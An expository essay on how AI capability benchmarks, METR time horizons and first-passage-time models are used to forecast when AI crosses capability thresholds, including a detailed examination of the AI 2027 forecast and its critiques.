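A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, the midpoint of the curve. With a slope of 1, a model one unit below the midpoint scores 27% and a model two units above it scores 88%, so the formula places them three units apart. That distance depends on the assumed curve. The table compares the curve with a straight line, on which every percentage point counts the same, and treats the gain from 27% to 50% as one unit in both cases.

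| Gain in score | Size on the logistic curve | Size on a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 2 | 0.4 |

The last ten points are as big an advance as the 38 points before them on the logistic curve, but about a quarter as big on the straight line. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at the top and bottom, and Lewis points out that it fitted the data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve. Lewis accepts that the choice makes little difference to the broad picture. It matters most for scores near 0% or 100%, which models get on tests that are much too hard or nearly saturated.

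The benchmark's slope adds another uncertainty. The steeper the slope, the more the score rises for a small gain in ability. If the slope is 2 instead of 1, the same two scores of 27% and 88% are only one and a half units of ability apart. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became more sensitive, scores could keep rising at the same rate. Using the index to distinguish such a slowdown from steady progress requires assuming that every benchmark follows a shifted and stretched version of the same curve.

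The index also has no natural zero or unit. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the original paper and scores about 150 in the public version because Epoch AI rescaled the index, so a score twice as high doesn't mean a model is twice as capable. Even comparing the sizes of two advances is difficult. By the original index, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, yet many users found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest this could be because users saw many intermediate models before GPT-5, or because the data on old models were too thin. Lewis thinks the intervals are just a product of the modelling assumptions. The index has no outside standard that could settle the question, whereas early thermometers could be checked against the freezing and boiling points of water.

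### Time horizons

METR's time horizon looks like a way out, since hours have a true zero and a unit that everyone understands. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to attempt each of its software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the influence of one very slow attempt. AI agents then try the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

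P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The number *β* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For a model with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if *β* is 1 and 15 minutes if *β* is 0.5.

A model succeeds about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, but its chances vary from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

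The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. On the update's new, harder tasks, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

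### Is each doubling an equal step?

Ho and colleagues found that the index closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, with one unit of the original index corresponding to a 40-fold increase in hours. This is why the index rises in a fairly straight line while the horizon curves steeply upwards. As Lewis puts it, the two graphs are essentially the same picture on different axes. The raw percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes also tracks the logarithm of the horizon, with each extra 6 percentage points corresponding to about one doubling.

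Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may have more to do with people than with AI. If the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them, steady gains in ability will appear as repeated doublings in hours. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors at tasks taken from METR's code, though few people would call them ten times as able. This supports Lewis's suggestion, but less than it first appears to, because the engineers' familiarity with the code probably explains much of the difference.

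Lewis also points to an odd consequence of treating hours as a direct measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, had one of 719. Measured in minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress. Any steady doubling has this property, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. Lewis relies on intuition when he calls this result absurd. He acknowledges that the exponential could still be a fair description of economic value, since employers pay for labor by the hour.

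Plotting the logarithm of the horizon avoids the oddity by making every doubling the same size, but equal numbers of doublings are not equal steps either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape instead, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted success more accurately than the straight line did on tasks left out of the fitting.

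This is stronger evidence than Lewis's thought experiments because it comes from the tasks themselves. It also matters for forecasts, since week-long or month-long tasks may not continue the pattern of shorter ones. If difficulty barely rises with length over some range of longer tasks, a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in horizon. If difficulty rises steeply, models could seem to stall while improving as fast as before.

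### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR had few tasks long enough to measure the best models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. But its estimate for Opus 4.6 a few weeks later was still very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses than measurements. By May, METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update addresses this with tasks far longer than those in the original suite.

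Guessed task times affect the position of the trend more than its slope. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error mostly doesn't matter for measuring how fast models are improving, but if a threshold lies at a fixed number of hours, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or more than four months at the latest rate. The doubling time could also be biased if METR assigned better people to harder tasks, which the public data are not detailed enough to check.

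### Unrealistic tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, whereas real projects involve colleagues, vague goals and years of background knowledge. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes treating success on such tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR accepts much of this. It says a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. It has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic checks. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) said many readers overstate the precision of its estimates and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support.

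METR defends the trend by pointing to similar exponential growth in other fields, at different absolute levels. If real work followed the same pattern, its time horizon would be shorter but would double just as often, and a forecaster could correct for the difference with a fixed delay. Naam (2026) disputes this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. Naam converts the capabilities index into a time horizon and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

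The 133-fold figure is rough. It depends on the conversion from the index, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. But even if the figure is ten times too large, the gap is still 13-fold. The difference in growth rates may matter more, because a constant correction cannot fix a gap that keeps widening. However, four months of data from one company is not enough to establish that the gap is widening.

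For dangerous capabilities, the kind of messiness matters too. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents at AI companies could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An attack on a defended network requires all three, so a time horizon measured on tidy programming tasks may overstate how close a model is to carrying one out.

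### Did progress speed up?

The fall in doubling time from seven to 3.6 months suggests that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April on four measures: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML V2 (a set of unusual machine-learning problems). It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months of results, then repeated this with progressively more data.

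Three of the measures showed strong evidence that progress since 2023 had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. Two lines described the trend best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 is the exception because of how companies train reasoning models. They partly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the ones that work. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. WeirdML V2 also involves code, but it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The test could also have missed a real acceleration, because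 WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. METR's latest results are consistent with the training explanation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful.

Lewis suggests instead that part of the acceleration comes from the tests. Benchmarks released since 2024 lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at. He estimates that these benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences in ability as older ones. METR's suite is similarly divided. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks that require many such actions in a row. The index and the time horizon may therefore both have started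 rising faster in 2024 because models moved from less sensitive tests to more sensitive ones.

Lewis calls his own evidence "far from conclusive", because newer benchmarks could be more sensitive and the index could still correct for this properly. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, found that steady exponential growth and faster-than-exponential growth fit METR's data equally well. Neither explanation of the 2024 speed-up gives much reason to expect the same acceleration in dangerous work that computers cannot easily check, such as laboratory biology. Hacking is easier to check, since an attacker can often tell at once whether an exploit has worked.

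### Ten rising scores are not ten warnings

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the rest. A new model's records on ten benchmarks therefore shouldn't count as ten separate warnings. Using a single number for each model, Ho and colleagues could predict on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

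The odds arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a record on any one of the ten benchmarks is twice as likely if the model has some dangerous capability as if it lacks it. Ten independent records would multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If all ten rose because of the same general improvement, the first record would double the odds and the other nine would add almost nothing. For a case in between, suppose the errors in ten equally good measurements have a correlation of 0.7 with one another. Their average is then only as precise as that of

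10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7) ≈ 1.4

independent measurements. The same applies to the apparent acceleration in 2024. The index and the time horizon agree, but if Lewis is right about the change in tests, they share the same error and do not confirm each other.

A score is more informative when it departs from the general pattern. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall ability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that included images. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code. By the same logic, a virology score that rises in line with a model's other scores provides little evidence about biology in particular. If it rises much faster than the others, evaluators have reason to look for a specific gain in that field.

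### What still holds

Most of these objections do not apply to ranking models by score. If one model outscores another on a reasonable test, it is probably better at what the test measures, even if equal gains in score do not reflect equal gains in ability. A developer can therefore use scores to decide which model to examine first, or to argue that a new model is no more capable than one the public has already used without harm.

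Scores are also useful when someone has matched a score on the same test to a real task. If evaluators know how well people who can do the dangerous work score, they can check whether a model scores higher or lower. This comparison only requires scores to rank ability, not to measure it in equal steps. Evaluators still need evidence that a model with an expert's score can do what the expert does. Testing the task directly is better where that is safe, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra on a browser engine. Lewis recommends breaking broad questions down in this way. To judge whether AI is a major hacking risk, he would look at actual incidents, insurance premiums and newly catalogued software flaws alongside test results.

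We can forecast a date without a perfect scale of ability if we have a measure that has risen regularly, a good reason to expect that to continue, and a known position for the threshold on that measure. Time horizons come closest to meeting the first condition. To meet the third, someone has to specify how many hours the dangerous task would take a skilled person and how reliably a model must complete it. An error in either shifts the forecast, even if the trend is smooth.

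## How can the time until a threshold is crossed be modelled?

Even with a good measure and a known threshold, we could not predict exactly when AI will cross it, because AI progress is uneven. A company may release two much better models in one quarter and none in the next. Statisticians handle this with a first-passage time, the moment when an unevenly changing quantity first reaches a given level. *Efficient Inference in First Passage Time Models* (Liu, Fengler and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from several fields, such as the time until a stock reaches a certain price or a neuron fires.

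### Steady progress with random noise

In the simplest model, ability rises at a steady average rate, called the drift, with random ups and downs around it. If *μ* is the drift in points a year and *σ* is the size of the noise, the ability gained after *t* years is

*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σW*(*t*).

Here *W*(*t*) is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that starts at zero and has a standard deviation of √*t* after *t* years. If the threshold is *d* points above today's level, the first-passage time *T* is the first moment at which *X*(*t*) equals *d*. As long as the drift is positive,

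mean of *T* = *d*/*μ*

variance of *T* = *dσ*²/*μ*³

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Φ((*μt* − *d*)/(*σ*√*t*)) + e^(2*μd*/*σ*²) × Φ(−(*μt* + *d*)/(*σ*√*t*)),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*.

For a threshold 10 points away, a drift of 5 points a year and noise of 3 points over a year, the average wait is 2 years and the standard deviation is about 10 months. The chance of crossing is 7% within one year, 58% within two and 88% within three.

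Noise widens the spread of possible crossing dates without changing the average wait, but drift affects both. Slower progress makes the date much harder to predict. If drift fell from 5 points a year to 2.5, the average wait would double to 4 years and the standard deviation would nearly triple, to 2.4 years.

The first part of the probability formula gives a 50% chance that ability is above the threshold at two years. The second part adds an 8% chance that ability crossed the threshold earlier and has since fallen back below it. For dangerous capabilities, the relevant probability is the total, 58%, because a model that crossed the threshold still exists even if its successor is weaker.

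A forecast that gives only the likely scores at each date doesn't determine the chance that a threshold will be crossed at some point. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that many sets of paths can produce identical forecasts for every date and still give different chances of crossing a threshold. For example, a forecaster might give each of the next three years a 20% chance of ending with the newest model above the threshold. If the three years always turn out the same way, the chance that at least one ends above the threshold is also 20%. It is 49% if the years are independent, and it could be as high as 60%. To get a single answer, the forecaster has to simulate whole paths and count how many cross the threshold.

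### When only a proxy is visible

Developers can measure dangerous ability only indirectly, through test scores. Engineers and doctors face a similar problem when they can't observe the wear inside a machine or the progress of a disease and can measure only something related to it, called a marker. In 1998 the statisticians Whitmore, Crowder and Lawless published a model that links two random processes, a visible marker and a hidden process. Failure happens when the hidden process reaches a threshold.

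Applied to AI, the marker is a benchmark score and the hidden process is the dangerous ability. Suppose both have a drift of 5 points a year and equal noise, and the dangerous ability starts 10 points below its threshold. In an ordinary quarter each would gain 1.25 points. This quarter the score gains 4, which is 2.75 more than expected. If *ρ* is the correlation between the unexpected movements of the two, the best estimate of the gain in dangerous ability is

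1.25 + *ρ* × 2.75.

| Correlation | Estimated gain in dangerous ability | Distance left | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 years |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 1.4 years |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 1.6 years |
| 0 | 1.25 | 8.75 | 1.75 years |

After an ordinary quarter, the expected wait would have been 1.75 years. The surprising score cuts it by more than six months if the proxy and the dangerous capability move together, but by only two months if the correlation is 0.3.

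This correlation is hard to estimate. Any two quantities that rise over the same period will look closely related on a graph, even if an unusually good quarter for one doesn't help predict the other. A forecaster needs to know whether they depart from their trends together. Without known dangerous models to check this on, the forecaster has to judge the correlation from less direct evidence, such as uplift trials.

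The table also treats the drift as known, but a large gain suggests both that less distance remains and that models are covering it faster. If the correlation is 1, the noise is 3 points over a year, and the forecaster's uncertainty about the drift has a standard deviation of 2 points a year, the 4-point quarter raises the estimated drift from 5 to about 6.1 points a year. At that pace, the remaining 6 points would take about 1 year instead of 1.2. Davidson (2026), a researcher who models AI progress, revised both estimates after METR's autumn assessment of AI research at Anthropic. He wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realized and was improving faster, so full automation was both closer and approaching more quickly.

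### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Companies describe their thresholds in words, so the distance *d* is usually uncertain too. A forecaster can express this as a prior, a judgment made in advance about how likely the threshold is to lie at each point on the scale. Let *S*(*c*) be the probability that it lies above *c*. If models have reached *c* without crossing it, the chance that the next *Δ* points will cross it is

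1 − *S*(*c* + *Δ*)/*S*(*c*).

Two forecasters agree that the threshold is above a score of 50. The first thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 100. The second has a long-tailed prior, with *S*(*c*) = 50/*c* above 50, which allows for a threshold far beyond 100. Both see the same models reach 60 and then 80 without crossing the threshold.

| Prior | Chance of crossing from 60 to 65 | Chance of crossing from 80 to 85 | Median threshold once 60 is safe | Median threshold once 80 is safe |
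|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 50 to 100 | 12.5% | 25% | 80 | 90 |
| Long-tailed | 7.7% | 5.9% | 120 | 160 |

The first forecaster should grow more alarmed with each safe step, because the threshold has to lie in the shrinking range that remains. The second should grow more relaxed, because each safe step makes a distant threshold more likely. The hazard rate, which is the chance of crossing the threshold per extra point given that it has not been crossed yet, rises as 1/(100 − *c*) for the first forecaster and falls as 1/*c* for the second. We cannot tell from the scores which forecaster is right.

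A uniform prior makes sense if the danger would clearly be present at some score. For example, a model that gets everything right on a test covering every step of a dangerous task has presumably crossed the threshold. A long-tailed prior makes more sense if the test may leave out whatever prevents people from carrying out the task. If that obstacle is manual skill, a model could keep improving at written questions for years without making anyone more dangerous.

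Both calculations assume that someone would notice the crossing. Suppose instead that a crossing is noticed only half the time. Under the uniform prior, there was a 60% chance that the threshold lay between 50 and 80. If models reach 80 with no sign of trouble, the chance that they have already crossed it falls only to 43%. A lack of warning signs is therefore much less reassuring if nobody has run tests that would reveal the ability.

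A company's announcement may not settle whether a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI said on September 6, 2026, that it had reached its goal of developing an "automated research intern". FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gave a 43% chance that this met FutureSearch's own definition of the milestone, partly because that definition required the system to be autonomous. It also gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its AI research thresholds by the end of 2027. Such a report would depend on Google DeepMind's testing and judgment as well as on its models.

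### When harm takes several abilities

Some harms require several abilities at once. Breaking into a well-defended network might take skill at writing exploits, moving between machines and staying hidden. If all three are necessary, the last threshold crossed sets the date:

*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃).

Once models write good enough exploits, a new record on an exploit benchmark doesn't bring the date of crossing the threshold closer. Forecasters should watch whichever ability is furthest behind, unless a surplus of one ability makes up for a shortage of another. For instance, an attacker who works fast enough may not need to stay hidden for long.

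Suppose three abilities each have a 58% chance of crossing their thresholds within two years, as in the first example. The chance that all three cross by then is 20% if they progress independently, but still 58% if they rise and fall together. If two independent abilities each take two years on average to cross, the average wait until both have crossed is nearly two and a half years.

A threshold is crossed sooner when any one of several abilities is enough than when all of them are needed, because the first ability to arrive sets the date. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking in two ways. If each had an independent 58% chance of happening within two years, the chance of at least one would be 82%. A forecast for "dangerous AI" can therefore change a great deal depending on whether the forecaster requires all the conditions or any one of them.

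### The *AI 2027* forecast

The best-known forecast of when a threshold will be crossed, based on benchmark trends, is the one behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers.

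Their first method extends the trend in METR's time horizon. They started from the best public model's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and assumed it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 10 years, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. Lifland thought a horizon of about six months on real work would be enough, but he required a much longer one on METR's tasks because they are easier than real ones. He was also very unsure, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years.

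The two forecasters also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doublings, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the last, and 10% to doublings that get slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Counting a work year as 2,000 hours, as they did, the median inputs give these waits:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait with steady doublings | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
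|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The 80-fold disagreement about the threshold changes the date by 28 months if each doubling takes the same time, but by less than eight months if each takes less time than the last. The full model added time for the coder to become cheap and fast, subtracted some because companies have better models internally than they release, and accounted for AI speeding up its own development. Thousands of simulations with different inputs gave a median of 2027 for both forecasters.

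The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters first estimated when models would score 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve. They then added the time needed to close the gaps between RE-Bench and real work at an AI company. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialized skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything the forecasters had missed.

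These gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress, before any speed-up from AI. Adding them is correct only if models cross the gaps one after another. If models crossed them in parallel, the total would be 18 months, the length of the longest gap. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore defined each milestone as everything in the previous one plus a further difficulty, so each gap is the extra time needed. But this means estimating, for example, how much harder vague instructions will be for a system that can already handle huge codebases, and nobody has such a system to test. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave much longer estimates for several gaps, including 11 months for large codebases and 18.3 for missing feedback. Their median for the second method was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic.

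Lifland and Jurkovic also made overall forecasts that allowed for factors outside the models. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, both later than 2027.

### A critique and a reply

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal examined the forecast's code. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objects most strongly to the shrinking doublings. If the first doubling takes *T*₀ and each later one takes a fraction *α* less time than the one before, then infinitely many doublings take

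*T*₀ + *T*₀(1 − *α*) + *T*₀(1 − *α*)² + … = *T*₀/*α*.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon or the threshold. A Reddit user ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

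Other curves fit the past data about as well as this one. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results and found a negligible difference in fit. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Across a wider set of six curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring some of the data, forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

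The write-up of the second method shows a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores that reaches 1.5 sometime in 2026, but the code never uses it. The forecasters instead entered their own ranges, which Lifland said the curve had informed. The curve also depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit put models close to it already, and they would never reach the target if the ceiling were below 1.5. It is hard to tell where an S-shaped curve will level off until it has clearly begun to do so.

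Lifland's team replied in detail that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), defending the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. They argue that because the time horizon measures tasks by how long people take, an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. They also think that long tasks depend more on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one task to another more easily than specialized knowledge does.

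The first argument is a good reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't establish when. The horizon could double at a steady rate until just before AI overtakes people on the longest tasks. Lifland intuitively estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the formula. His estimates suggested that the formula bends too early. He kept it because he found no better one that was equally simple. That is reasonable for a rough model, but it provides little evidence for the resulting dates.

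The reply also explains the nanosecond result. If doublings get easier as the horizon grows, a model with a much shorter horizon should also start with a much longer doubling time, but the Reddit user changed only the horizon. This explanation addresses the starting point, but the forecast date still depends very little on where the threshold is, because the forecast assumes that the horizon will become infinite within a few years. The forecast's reliability therefore depends on that assumption.

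The team made a mistake in calculating how much AI speeds up research. The model expressed this as a multiplier, where 1 means no help. The multiplier was meant to rise from about 1.1 in 2025 to a median of 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had intended to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1 (0.1 and 7.5) and then add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. Correcting this made the median date about nine months later.

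This and other corrections and improvements, many suggested by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team regards such revisions as normal in a new field and thinks a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The two sides disagree more about how much weight to give such a model than about the facts. They agree that many curves fit the data, which titotal considers a reason not to base important decisions on any of them. But Lifland's team thinks people have to assume some date when they make plans, even if they never state it.

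### How the forecast changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. It also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Fully automated AI research requires both abilities, so an AI system with high coding scores but poor research taste would not be enough.

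The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because of changes in how it handled AI's effect on research. These changes moved the date more than all the new evidence since April did. The new dates were still within the wide ranges of the original forecast, but the median depended heavily on modelling choices that could not be checked against any benchmark.

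New evidence then moved the dates in the other direction. The medians below are for an automated coder. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland lead the group.

| Forecast | Lifland's median | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2032 | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | mid-2030 | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | January 2030 | November 2027 |

The April change had two causes. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters shortened their estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the threshold itself, cutting the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

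By August, the group no longer thought the time horizon was the best basis for the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extend the trend in uplift, measured here as the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

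Uplift is closer to what the forecasters care about, but it is harder to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff gave a factor of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered its result too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The forecasters found it encouraging that uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates, but they chose the uncertain inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams.

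The group had also been checking whether events were keeping up with the *AI 2027* scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data center construction. By the group's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. This is the marker problem again, because the proxies were fairly close to schedule while uplift, the quantity that mattered, was far behind. Revenue was at 80% at the time and later overtook the prediction.

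The gap between benchmarks and real effects seemed to close very quickly that autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%.

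All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. This is a harder milestone than the automated coder, which Lifland had not expected before 2030. The group's simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group also kept only the simulated paths from its existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the paths to match a slower speed-up in May as well ruled out many of the steepest ones, so the median moved later.

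If METR is right, the earlier model was badly wrong about 2026, and the group could not firmly establish why. But METR said it would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and outsiders cannot check most of its evidence. A forecast that moves by a year or more because of one estimate could move back if the next estimate is lower. The record so far gives no reason to assume that errors in such models always make danger look closer than it is, because the first version's forecast was too early, as its makers later judged, but its successors' forecasts were too late.

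### From 27 hours to a month or a year

The table shows how much the projected crossing date depends on the assumed threshold and doubling time. It starts from a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success, the longest that Kinniment and colleagues found for public models in November 2026, and compares their doubling time of 3.6 months with the older trend of seven months. A work month is about 167 hours and a work year is 2,000 hours.

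| Required horizon | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 3.6 months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months | 17 months |

The table is arithmetic rather than a forecast, because nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at either horizon, and it leaves out noise, any slowdown and the lead that companies' internal models may have. If doubling times shrink, the wait for the nearer threshold barely changes, and the wait for the farther one falls by five months. Going back to the older doubling time adds 21 months to the wait for the farther threshold.

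The required reliability matters about as much. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that in METR's original results, the horizon at 80% success was about a fifth of the horizon at 50%. If the dangerous task needs 80% reliability and that ratio still holds, every date in the table becomes 2.3 doublings later, which is about eight months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one.

The type of task can shift the date further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. On ordinary internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on the suite. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or nearly 16 months at the faster rate. If a dangerous task consists mostly of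 work that a computer can check, models may already have passed a threshold that a forecast based on METR's suite would place more than a year away.

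## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or made by the way they are scored?

Forecasts that extend a trend, like the alert thresholds described earlier, depend on ability not jumping suddenly from one model to the next. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models show such jumps.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that could not have been predicted just by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, until their scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ operations.

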